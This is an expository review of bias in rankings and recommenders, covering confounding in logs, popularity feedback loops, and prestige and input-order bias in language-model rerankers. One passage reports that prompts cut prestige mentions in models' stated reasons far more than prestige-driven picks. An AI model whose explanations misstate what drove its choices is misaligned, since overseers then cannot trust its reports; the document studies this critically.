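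| B | 12 from 100 (12%) | 27 from 900 (3%) | 39 from 1,000 (3.9%) |

B has a higher click rate than A on both devices, but A's overall click rate is more than twice B's. This reversal, an example of *Simpson's paradox*, happens because people click much more on mobile, whatever they see, and the old rule gave A most of the mobile showings.

The shop wants to know what would happen if it showed an item to everybody, which is

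Σ P(click | item, device) × P(device),

with the sum taken over the two devices. The total column gives something else:

Σ P(click | item, device) × P(device | item shown).

The correct calculation changes only the weights. Half of the 2,000 showings were on mobile, so each weight is one half, and the click rates are (10 + 2)/2 = 6 percent for A and (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5 percent for B. Showing everyone B would bring 150 clicks, compared with 120 for A. The old rule brought 131, so a shop that trusted the totals and switched to A would lose clicks.

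The shop can run into this problem even though it knows which device each visitor used. In economics or medicine, the confounder is often something nobody measured, but a recommender's owners have a record of everything that went into its choices. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, show how a team can still introduce confounding by ignoring a recorded feature. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are two facts about the user, and x₂ could be the device.

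On Day 0 the system recommends items at random. The team trains a model to predict clicks from x₁ and the item, ignoring x₂. This is fine even if x₂ affects clicks, because x₂ did not influence who saw which item.

On Day 1 the system recommends the item with the highest predicted click rate given x₁, plus a few random items. Clicks go up. The team then trains a new model on that day's log, using both features.

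On Day 2 the new model goes live and clicks go up again. But the team decides that x₂ isn't worth the engineering effort, so it goes back to the Day 0 method and trains a model on x₁ alone, using the Day 2 log.

On Day 3 the click rate falls. The training method is the one that worked before, but x₂ helped decide which users saw which item in the Day 2 log. Leaving x₂ out of the model repeats the mistake of the shop that looked only at totals, and the model ranks the wrong item higher for some users.

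On Day 4 the problem is gone because the model learns from the Day 3 log, in which x₂ did not affect the recommendations. Merkov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation with 400,000 samples, ten items to recommend, and five possible values for each feature.

So a team that drops a feature can wait until the old log is out of use. Waiting doesn't help during an *A/B test*, in which a company splits its users at random between two versions of a system and compares the results. In a second simulation, version A used only x₁ and version B used both x₁ and x₂. When both versions learned from one shared log, B kept adding recommendations that depended on x₂, and A's click rate was lower for as long as the test ran. This problem disappeared when each version learned only from its own users, although each model then had less data. With a shared log, the team would overestimate the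 value of x₂, because B's data lowered A's click rate.

Shared data can also distort a test in the other direction, making two algorithms look more alike than they are. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied a test on a large commercial recommender that gave some countries an algorithm favouring recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, engagement with this content was higher where users had previously consumed much the same things as users in countries with the new one. The old algorithm had apparently learned from the new one's data. But this overlap was not randomly assigned, so the countries may have differed in other ways.

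Separate logs can also bias the comparison because, as Brennan and colleagues point out, having less data can hurt one version more than the other. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested shared and separate logs with live ads. The reference was a model that received all the traffic and trained only on data from its own recommendations. The advertiser paid 19.58 per click in local currency under the reference model, 9.73 under a model trained on a shared log, and 10.74 under one trained on a separate log. Both models look far off, but the test covered one advertiser for three days, and the confidence intervals overlap. In a simulation with far more data, separate logs brought the model about eight times closer to the reference than shared logs did.

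Confounding can also become permanent when a system combines models that use different features. Many systems multiply the predicted chance of a click by the predicted chance that a click leads to a sale. If different teams build the two models and choose different features, each model lacks features that affect recommendations through the other. Merkov and colleagues note that there is a good reason to choose different features, since the sales model can learn only from clicks and so has much less data. Because both models stay in use, new logs are confounded too, and waiting for old ones to expire won't help.

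It is unclear how common all this is. Merkov and colleagues use the word "pervasive" in their paper's title, but they base it on what they call "reasonable speculation", because companies rarely publish how they train their models. They argue that avoiding the problem takes a lot of discipline and that no paper describes a company doing it. There is slightly more evidence on A/B tests, since Oh and colleagues, who work at an advertising company, describe training both versions on a shared log as standard practice.

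## How a ranking changes the data it is later built from

Position bias carries over into the next ranking if that ranking uses clicks, links or sales as evidence of quality. The items at the top then stay there and collect still more of them.

Suppose a website ranks two songs by their total clicks. Of its visitors, 80 percent look at the song in first place and 40 percent look at the song in second. Of the people who look, 40 percent click on song A and 60 percent click on song B, the better song. If A starts on top, it gets 32 clicks from every 100 visitors and B gets 24, so A stays on top and its lead keeps growing. If B starts on top, it gets 48 clicks to A's 16 and stays there. The final ranking therefore depends on which song started on top. Because the first place gets twice as much attention, the song in second place can catch up only if people who look at it are more than twice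 as likely to click as people who look at the song in first.

### Eight copies of the same market

It is hard to tell whether a real-world hit succeeded by luck, because history happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this by running the same small music market eight times in parallel.

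In one experiment, 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, could listen to as many of 48 songs by little-known bands as they liked. They rated each song they listened to and could then download it for free.

A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

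The researchers ran this design twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In experiment 1, every participant saw the songs in a different random order, so only the download counts could influence them. In experiment 2, the worlds listed the songs from most to least downloaded.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in a world. They measured its quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts, which is about as good a measure of quality as one can get for a pop song.

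In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. The measure of this variation was the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Small groups differ by chance, so the researchers compared this figure with the difference between random halves of the independent group, each about the size of one world. The worlds differed more than the halves did (p < 0.01 in experiment 1 and p < 0.001 in experiment 2). The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result.

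Both inequality and unpredictability were higher in experiment 2, where popular songs also appeared at the top of the list. This comparison is weaker than the others because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two experiments. Women made up 36 percent of participants in experiment 1 and 74 percent in experiment 2, and the page layout changed too. Still, the result is what one would expect from position bias. The median participant listened to only one of the 48 songs, so songs far down the list probably got few listens.

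*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the loop more directly by showing participants unpopular songs as popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Quality can't explain this, because the researchers had invented the early lead.

### Networks that grow by their own ranking

The music market had a fixed set of songs, but in science and on the web new items keep arriving, and a ranking that favours old items can hide them. Zhang, Medo and colleagues (2018), in *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks*, simulated what happens when newcomers use such a ranking to decide what to link to. In preferential attachment, by contrast, popular items attract links whether or not anyone looks at a ranking.

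Each simulated network grew to 10,000 items, and every new item made six links to existing ones. The researchers gave each item j a fixed quality q_j. With probability β, a newcomer followed the ranking and linked to item j with probability

r_j^(−α) / Σ_l r_l^(−α),

where r_j is the item's position in the ranking. Otherwise it went by quality and linked to item j with probability

q_j / Σ_l q_l.

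The number α sets how strongly newcomers prefer the top places. For a ranking of 10,000 items, the formula sends the following shares of the ranking-driven links to the top:

| α | To first place | To the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |

The researchers then compared networks where newcomers followed a raw count of links with networks where they followed an age-corrected count, which compares each item only with items of about the same age. With α = 1 and β = 0.7, the correlation between quality and the final number of links was 0.12 under the raw count and 0.35 under the corrected one. The corrected count did better at every setting where newcomers used the ranking at all, and it spread links more evenly.

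When α was above about 1, however, both did worse than a ranking in random order. A higher α gives a few items at the top a larger share of the ranking-driven links. Thousands of others then get so few links that good and bad ones look alike, which lowers the correlation across the whole network. A random ranking spreads these links around, so the links from newcomers who go by quality can separate good items from bad ones.

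I don't think this is an argument for random rankings. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 best items were among the 100 most popular, and the age-corrected ranking did best at every value of α. A random list is also useless for finding something good. A compromise that gave five of the top ten places to randomly drawn items spread links more evenly than the age-corrected ranking alone. It did little harm to quality when α was below 1 but considerable harm above that.

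The researchers also fitted the model to real citations, including those among 1,615 physics papers about networks. In the best fit, authors followed the raw citation ranking half the time (α = 0.5), well below the level at which a random ranking performs best.

The model fit the data roughly, missing a paper's citation count by 3.1 on average when the average paper had only 5.1 citations. Some of that error is unavoidable in a random model. A bigger problem is that nobody knows the true quality of the papers, so the researchers used the age-corrected citation count in its place. The exercise therefore can't show whether an age-corrected ranking would help good papers. It does suggest that citations would be spread more evenly, provided that authors choose references the way the model assumes.

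### Copying the people at the top

People can also change what they do in response to a ranking. Universities, for example, may copy the top universities. In *Don't follow the leader*, Livan (2019) simulated 200 agents who each choose among 1,000 possible actions, much as researchers choose a field.

One model assigns each field a potential payoff and each researcher an aptitude for each field, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. A researcher's actual payoff in a field is the product of the two. Someone with an aptitude of 0.3 in a field with a potential payoff of 0.9 gets 0.27, less than the 0.45 they would get with an aptitude of 0.9 in a field with a potential payoff of 0.5.

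Researchers are ranked by their total earnings so far. After each round, a researcher stays in the same field with a probability equal to what they just earned. Those who leave have a probability q of copying the field of someone ranked above them, and otherwise pick a field at random.

Total earnings rose with the amount of copying, q, until about 0.9 and then dipped slightly. Inequality also rose, and at high values of q the bottom tenth earned less than at lower values. When q was 0.9, the researchers at the top soon all worked in the same field and the ranking barely changed after that.

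Livan also checked whether the most able researchers were the most successful, using two measures of ability. The correlation between success and average earnings across all fields fell steadily as copying increased. The correlation between success and earnings in a researcher's best field rose until q was about 0.3 and then fell, so by the second measure, a little copying made the outcome fairer.

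The agents in this model have no memory, and they earn the same in a field however crowded it is. *Imitation versus serendipity in ranking dynamics*, by De Domenico, Caccioli and colleagues (2024), changes the second assumption so that agents earn more in more crowded fields. This produced a sharp switch between two regimes. When copying dominated, everyone ended up in one field, and earnings had no correlation with average skill. With no random choice, that field was of below-average value to society in about a fifth of the simulations. The new assumption makes crowding more likely, and it may not hold in some real fields, where newcomers have to compete for the same jobs and grants.

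### Recommenders that retrain on their own results

In recommender systems, the best-known result of this loop is *popularity bias*. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the concentration of most ratings on a few popular items, which leaves the other items under-represented in the data. In MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings, about 20 percent of the films have about 65 percent of the ratings. A model trained on these data learns mostly about the popular films and recommends them disproportionately often. Some of this concentration is deserved, since good films attract viewers, but we can't determine how much from the ratings alone.

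Popularity bias also combines with *positivity bias*, the tendency of people to rate mainly what they like. Mansoury and colleagues found that high ratings of films, books, restaurants and local businesses went disproportionately to popular items. When they changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest possible rating and trained a recommender on the altered data, it recommended a wider range of items but was less accurate.

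This test is not very informative. Many people really did like those films, and a model trained on one-star ratings instead of five-star ratings will naturally recommend them less. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the test data had the same biases as the original training data.

Their second approach is more convincing. They replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, so popular items no longer had systematically higher values. In most cases, this spread recommendations more evenly across items, and sometimes it also improved accuracy. In one of the less favourable cases, on MovieLens, evenness rose by 76 percent while accuracy fell by 7.6 percent. The paper calls such losses negligible compared with the gains, which seems to understate them.

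These experiments trained each model once, so they show only how data affect recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, also simulated how recommendations affect later data. They started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories and simulated two more years of shopping. At the end of each simulated month, they retrained the recommender on recent purchases, including the simulated ones. They tested seven recommenders and varied how often shoppers picked from the recommended list instead of choosing for themselves.

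As shoppers relied more on recommendations, each person's purchases became more evenly spread over the categories they bought. Across all shoppers, though, purchases became more concentrated under most of the recommenders. Both can happen if a system recommends the same items to everybody. The recommender LightGCN nearly did this. When shoppers always followed its recommendations, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the overlap between different people's purchases rose by as much as 110 percent.

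The outcome of this loop seems to depend a lot on the algorithm. With NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven, the overlap between shoppers fell by up to 33 percent, and total purchases were about as evenly spread when shoppers always followed the recommendations as when they never did.

A newer simulation, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), held shoppers' reliance on recommendations fixed and followed them over time. Each person's consumption became less diverse as the loop went on, for every recommender and dataset in the study. This is compatible with the earlier result, because people who rely more on recommendations can have more varied purchases than people who rely on them less, even while everyone's variety is shrinking.

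### Evidence from a real platform

Good field experiments on these loops are rare, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to platform restrictions, short observation periods and poor reproducibility. They cite an earlier controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a real shopping site, where recommendations made each person's purchases more diverse but purchases overall less diverse. This agrees with Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, but it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of retraining.

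The best recent evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which studies an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. In 2022, the platform got 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to bed. For one week, it gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder.

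Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. In their explanation, the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because those users rarely saw such videos, they produced little data that could correct the mistake. The reminders produced new data, and the recommender kept showing more of these videos after the boost ended.

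If this is right, a temporary change in a ranking changed later rankings by altering the data they were built from. Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use. Retraining is a less certain cause, because the platform didn't keep the recommender frozen for some users as a comparison. The videos may simply have got people interested in celebrities. Only 18 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others, so the effect is surprisingly large. The later shift towards celebrity content in people's feeds favours the retraining explanation, but a recommender would also show more celebrity videos to people whose tastes had changed.

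The loop here also corrected a ranking that had shown people too little of something, whereas the models mostly describe rankings that keep promoting what is already popular. Both happen because a recommender learns little about items it rarely shows.

The music experiments are good evidence that showing people what is popular changes what they choose, and the sleep campaign makes it likely that a real recommender picks up such changes. Neither shows that popularity on a real platform drifts away from quality over years, or that its rankings stop changing. The simulations produce both results, but partly because their designers chose how people react to a ranking and, in the growth and imitation models, how good each item is.

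Mariani and Lü recommend measuring how people behave and basing the models on those measurements. Zhang and colleagues propose field experiments in which different groups choose from different rankings. Testing the whole feedback loop would also require that each group's choices feed only its own ranking, as in the eight music worlds, and that the experiment run long enough to retrain the rankings many times.

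## How language models rank by prestige and input order

A language model can rank items that nobody has linked to or clicked on, because it works from their descriptions. A search system usually fetches some candidates first with a fast method. It then puts them in a prompt as a numbered list under the user's question, with an instruction to return the numbers in ranked order. Long lists may have to be split into overlapping batches. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used batches of 20 passages, each starting 10 passages after the last. Other systems have the model pick only the best item, or choose the better of two.

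The developer can get a full ranking from a single run, without waiting for a written answer. Before it writes anything, a model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the developer can rank the candidates by the probability of their numbers.

When a language model ranks papers, nothing limits it to the relevant parts of the prompt. Author names, if the prompt includes them, can affect the ranking, and so can the arbitrary order in which the program lists the papers.

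### Same paper, different credentials

Jinadu and colleagues measured the effect of prestige with a *counterfactual test*. They changed one attribute of an item, held the rest fixed and checked whether the model's choice changed. The idea comes from studies of hiring, in which researchers send employers the same application under different names.

They wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science and paired each with ten papers: three with top credentials, three middling, two low and two very recent. Each list came in three versions. The original had the real details. In the swapped version, prestigious papers exchanged their venue (the journal or conference), citation count and author details with obscure ones. In one list, a paper from a leading conference with 767 citations swapped these details with a paper that had 60. In the inflated version, a middling paper got an elite venue,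 elite affiliations, authors with an h-index of 50 to 80, and three to five times its real citations. The titles, abstracts and order of the list stayed the same.

Eight models answered every question in every version, under three different instructions. Swapping changed 39.2 percent of the picks, and inflation changed 21.7 percent.

| Model | Picks changed by swapping | Picks changed by inflation |
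|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |

The first three are large commercial models from around the start of 2026, and the other five are small models that anyone can download.

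These figures probably overstate the effect of prestige. The models ran at their default settings, which add some randomness to the answers, and each comparison used a single run of the original prompt. Some picks would have changed if the researchers had simply asked the same question twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, deal with this by sending every original prompt a second time and computing an *excess*:

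excess = share of answers changed by the manipulation − share changed by plain repetition.

If 15 percent of picks changed on repetition, for instance, the 21.7 percent for inflation would shrink to an excess of 6.7 percent.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes would not favour prestige. Papers with top credentials made up 30 percent of each list and got 52.1 percent of the picks. After the swap, the same papers got 32.5 percent, and the low group's share rose from 11.8 to 20.2 percent. Of the picks that changed after inflation, 68.2 percent moved to a paper with higher prestige, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Subtracting the downward moves from the upward ones leaves about 8 percent of all picks, a more cautious estimate of the effect of prestige than the 21.7 percent that changed. The middling group's total share rose even less, from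 20.8 to 22.8 percent.

To find out which credentials matter most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which all ten papers in a list had the same title and abstract and differed only in their credentials. Venue had the most influence, with a weight of 0.35 out of 1, followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), citations (0.14) and affiliation (0.03). The pilot used only Gemma, Llama and Mistral, so the ranking of credentials may be different for the commercial models. The credentials predicted the models' picks poorly (a McFadden R² of 0.033, where 0 means no predictive value). Since the papers were otherwise identical, much of the choice must have depended on something else, such as chance or the order of the list.

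### Telling the model to ignore prestige

The obvious remedy for prestige bias is to instruct the model to ignore prestige. The neutral instruction was to choose the paper that best addresses the query. The mild one was to judge technical merit and relevance and to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one, labelled as critical, was to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract.

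Swapping changed 31.4 percent of the picks under the strong instruction, compared with 44.2 percent under the neutral one. The strong instruction lowered the rate for all eight models. The mild instruction lowered the overall rate only slightly, to 41.9 percent, and raised it by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points for the three commercial models. This increase is statistically significant for the three together (p = 0.02) but not for any one of them, so the true increase may be smaller.

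The mild instruction also left out venues, the strongest signal in the pilot. The strong one named them, so it may have worked better because it covered more, not because it was more emphatic. Neither did much against inflation; even the strong instruction cut the share of changed picks only from 21.8 to 21.0 percent.

The instructions affected the models' explanations more than their picks. Each model gave a short reason for its choice, and the share of reasons that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6 percent under the neutral instruction to 7.6 percent under the strong one. That is a drop of three quarters, but the number of changed picks fell by less than a third, so a developer who read only the explanations would think the problem was nearly solved. The explanations were also a poor guide to individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned prestige about twice as often as GPT-5.4, but the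 two changed their picks at similar rates.

### Peer review, experts and topics

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on peer review in *Prestige over merit*. They took ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, removed the authors' names, and had GPT-4o-mini assess them as an editor and as a reviewer. They put 40 invented names on the papers and paired each name in turn with Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby. They ran every combination 50 times, enough to average out the randomness.

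A little-known affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent. It raised the share of recommended rejections from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, a barely significant increase (p = 0.045). The average effects of gender and race were 0.3 percent or less, but a little-known affiliation hurt women more than men.

These effects are much smaller than the 39.2 percent from the paper recommendations, but that figure measures choices, while these measure changes in scores. If two candidates are almost level, a one percent change in a score can reverse their order. A selective journal had also already accepted the papers, so few were close to rejection. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

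Some models stated in their reviews how they used the affiliation. *Justice in Judgment* (2025), another audit of peer review, quotes one review that treats authors from Carnegie Mellon as a good sign, and another, by a Gemini model, that treats an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a hint of scarce resources.

Naming experts is a different task because the model has to recall the candidates from memory. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four fields of AI. They found no evidence that the models favoured men, white scholars or scholars from rich countries. The study is weak evidence on prestige. Only 15 percent of GPT-4o's recommendations and 20 percent of Claude's counted as correct, and the rules excluded any paper with fewer than 100 citations, which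 makes it hard to tell whether the models prefer highly cited work. According to the abstract, they do, but according to the results section, the papers they recommended had fewer citations on average than the truly important ones. Jinadu and colleagues cite another audit in which models asked to name top physicists favoured senior, highly cited people.

The effect of a name can also depend on the other names in the list. In *Who Gets Cited?*, He (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic a paper's abstract and a list of possible references, each with either male or female names. GPT-4o favoured the male names when one gender outnumbered the other. No model favoured either gender in lists with equal numbers of male and female names, so a test that used only balanced lists would have missed the bias.

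Some attributes, such as a paper's topic, don't allow a counterfactual test. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles in the life sciences. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells and lower scores to work on surveys, patients and students. Nobody can turn a survey of students into a study of viruses while keeping everything else the same, so the gap could reflect bias or a real difference in quality. But Gemma 3 27B rated machine-learning research relatively higher than GPT-OSS-120B did, and when two models disagree systematically, at least one of them must be biased.

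### Is prestige a fair clue?

A good venue usually means that referees have checked a paper, so a sensible reader who has seen only the abstract would give the venue some weight. Perhaps the models are just doing the same.

Howell and colleagues reply that the text was identical in every condition, so the affiliation carried no extra information about it. This is true from the researchers' point of view, but the model receives only one version of the paper and cannot tell that the text is the same in the others. In the world that produced its training data, two papers with similar abstracts probably do differ in quality on average if one appeared in a much better venue. The objection is stronger against the paper recommendations, where the models received only titles and abstracts and the venue could be a clue to the quality of the rest of the paper.

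A better reply is that the user asked for the paper that best fits a question, which is why Jinadu and colleagues count the effect as bias. But "best addresses the query" could mean either the closest match or the most reliable answer. The strong instruction removes this ambiguity by telling the model to ignore prestige. Picks that still follow prestige under that instruction are biased on either reading, although some of the 31.4 percent that changed did so by chance.

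Even if prestige counts as evidence, the model should weigh it correctly, and at least some of what a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, associates with prestige is false. When Howell and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano to write CVs for their invented authors, the ones at Harvard and Stanford were far more likely to have tenure. In reality, tenure is more common at American institutions that do less research.

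Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations from the prompt. This is easier with a model than with human reviewers, who often guess who wrote a paper, but a model can sometimes guess too. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. The same problem may affect the test by Jinadu and colleagues, which kept the titles and abstracts word for word. A model that recognises a famous paper may recall its authors' real credentials, whatever the prompt shows.

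### The order of the list

A candidate's position in the prompt also affects how models rank it. This position bias resembles the one in users' clicks, but the two can differ in strength. In an experiment on choosing songs, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people favored the top of the list far more than most models did.

Qiao and colleagues suggest two causes for the effect of input order. First, the models' design tends to make them give a lot of attention to the beginning of a text and less to text far from the question. Second, developers train ranking models on lists from an earlier search system that put most of the relevant passages near the top, so a model can learn to expect relevant passages there. Click data has a similar problem when the logging policy is good, because relevant items then tend to appear near the top.

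A *permutation test* measures how much input order matters by shuffling the same candidates repeatedly and comparing the resulting rankings. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) ran this test with 20 shuffles per user on models recommending films from MovieLens and books from Amazon. The main results are for lists of 25. They ranked candidates by the probability the model assigned to each candidate's number. These probabilities are always the same for the same prompt, so any difference between two rankings came from the shuffle.

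They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of items in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

The test covered three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and four methods:

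- **Single pass** ranks the list once, as it stands.
- **Bootstrapping** ranks three shuffled copies and combines them by giving each item points for its place in each ranking.
- **SGS** asks for the best item, removes it, shuffles the rest and asks again until the list is empty.
- **STELLA** first measures how the model's picks depend on position, using lists in which the relevant item is known. It then shows the model the new list in up to ten orders and updates each item's probability of being the right one.

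The table gives the results for Mistral on MovieLens. The hit rate is the share of users for whom the top five included a film they later watched or rated.

| Method | Hit rate | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 47.9% | 0.63 | 81% | 1 |
| Bootstrapping | 47.9% | 0.75 | 87% | 3 |
| STELLA | 54.9% | 0.06 | 53% | up to 10 |
| SGS | 48.4% | 0.81 | 91% | 25 |

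STELLA had the best hit rate for every model on both datasets, although its lead on Amazon Books was a point or less. It also had the lowest τ in every case, below 0.13, so two shuffles of the same list gave almost unrelated rankings. SGS was the most consistent throughout, but it needs one run per item and hardly improved the hit rate.

STELLA gives the best recommendations but the least stable ranking, probably in part because it learns only from the model's top pick in each run. It learns a lot about the few items that get picked and very little about the others, whose order is then nearly arbitrary. A list of 25 has 300 pairs, and τ weights a swap between the last two places the same as one between the first two. The top five, which users mostly care about, could therefore be fairly stable while τ is close to zero.

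Bito and colleagues also checked how often items in each input position reached the top five. With a single pass, Llama ranked items from early in the prompt in the top five less often than later ones. STELLA made these rates more even on average, but the ranking still changed completely each time the input was shuffled. In the simple model of scores, the systematic part of the error got smaller and the random part got much larger. A test for position bias would miss the random part, since a completely random ranking favors no position.

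### Newer models and longer lists

The models in that test were small and old by the standards of late 2026. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on 439 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. They hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

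Other recent results are less reassuring:

- Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked models which of two qualities an AI system should develop. Two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, reversed nearly half of their clear choices when the options swapped places.
- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries changed the verdict in 24 percent of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, when the models had to choose one.
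- *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's answer depended on the order. The model chose whatever came second in 794 of them and whatever came first in just one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no such preference.

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs with a clear winner and had the models write a short explanation before the verdict. Yazan's questions had no right answer, and the models had their reasoning switched off. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning reduces position bias. When they moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from A to D, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by 15.3 points. Prompting it to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points. Larger models varied less, and models trained to reason at length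 hardly varied at all. These tests used question answering, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking.

Order seems to matter more when there are more candidates to rank. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. They measured how often each model was right in every order they tried, as a share of its average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, this share was 97.8 percent with 4 options and 44.2 percent with 151.

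The fall is partly a product of the measure, because Liu and colleagues tried as many orders as there were options. A model that went wrong at random in one order out of 200 would be right in all of 4 orders 98 percent of the time, but in all of 151 orders only 47 percent of the time. So the two figures don't prove that a single reshuffle does more harm in a long list. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) provides better evidence. It found that the answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B depended more on the order when there were more options. The changes happened mostly where the model was unsure. With 20 options, about 70 percent of Gemma's changes were between two of its few leading candidates. When the order of the prompt decides between two nearly equal papers, the choice makes little difference to the searcher but may matter a lot to the author whose paper is left out.

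### Training the order out

Shuffling the input each time a model is used requires extra runs, so some researchers try to train the model to depend less on input order. Qiao and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on lists in which each passage appeared in many different positions, and gave more weight in training to the moves between input and output positions that the model rarely made. When they shuffled the input, their model's quality score fell from 52.4 to 52.0 out of 100 on average, while a comparable model without the corrections fell from 51.6 to 49.8.

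Liu and colleagues found that more shuffling in training had little effect, but their starting model had already been trained on data with the right answers spread evenly over all positions. Their preferred remedy, *tree attention*, processes each option with access to the question but not to the other options, so the order can't affect the result, and it needs only one run. Added to a trained model without retraining, it removed the sensitivity to order and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

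Ignoring the order can make results worse. The model from Qiao and colleagues did worse than an uncorrected one when the relevant passage was among the first four in the prompt, where a good search system tends to put it. A model that ignores a meaningful order loses information about relevance, though it usually loses nothing if the candidates arrive in alphabetical order or by date.

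## Parallels and differences with bias in machine learning

Mariani and Lü write that confounding factors can bias rankings "in a similar way as machine learning algorithms". They back this with a reference to a survey and don't go into detail. Four causes of bias in rankings do have a close relative in machine learning, but the match is never exact:

| Cause | In rankings | In machine learning | Main difference |
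|---|---|---|---|
| A factor that goes along with the target | Age or prestige raises a paper's score | A classifier relies on a clue such as which hospital took an X-ray | Old papers have an advantage in nearly all citation data, while the clue may fail in new data |
| A poor proxy | Citations stand in for quality | A model learns to predict the wrong thing | Developers can sometimes find a better label, but nobody has one for the quality of papers |
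| Missing data | Items that nobody sees get no clicks | The training sample is unlike the population | The ranking itself creates the gap |
| Feedback | Popular items rise and become more popular | A model learns from the results of its own decisions | Citations add up for ever, while developers can discard old logs |

### Clues that work only in some data

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the answers in its training data. Sometimes it learns a *spurious correlation*, an association that helps in the training data but does not reflect the target.

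*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented this with chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0 percent at Indiana University's hospitals.

Researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

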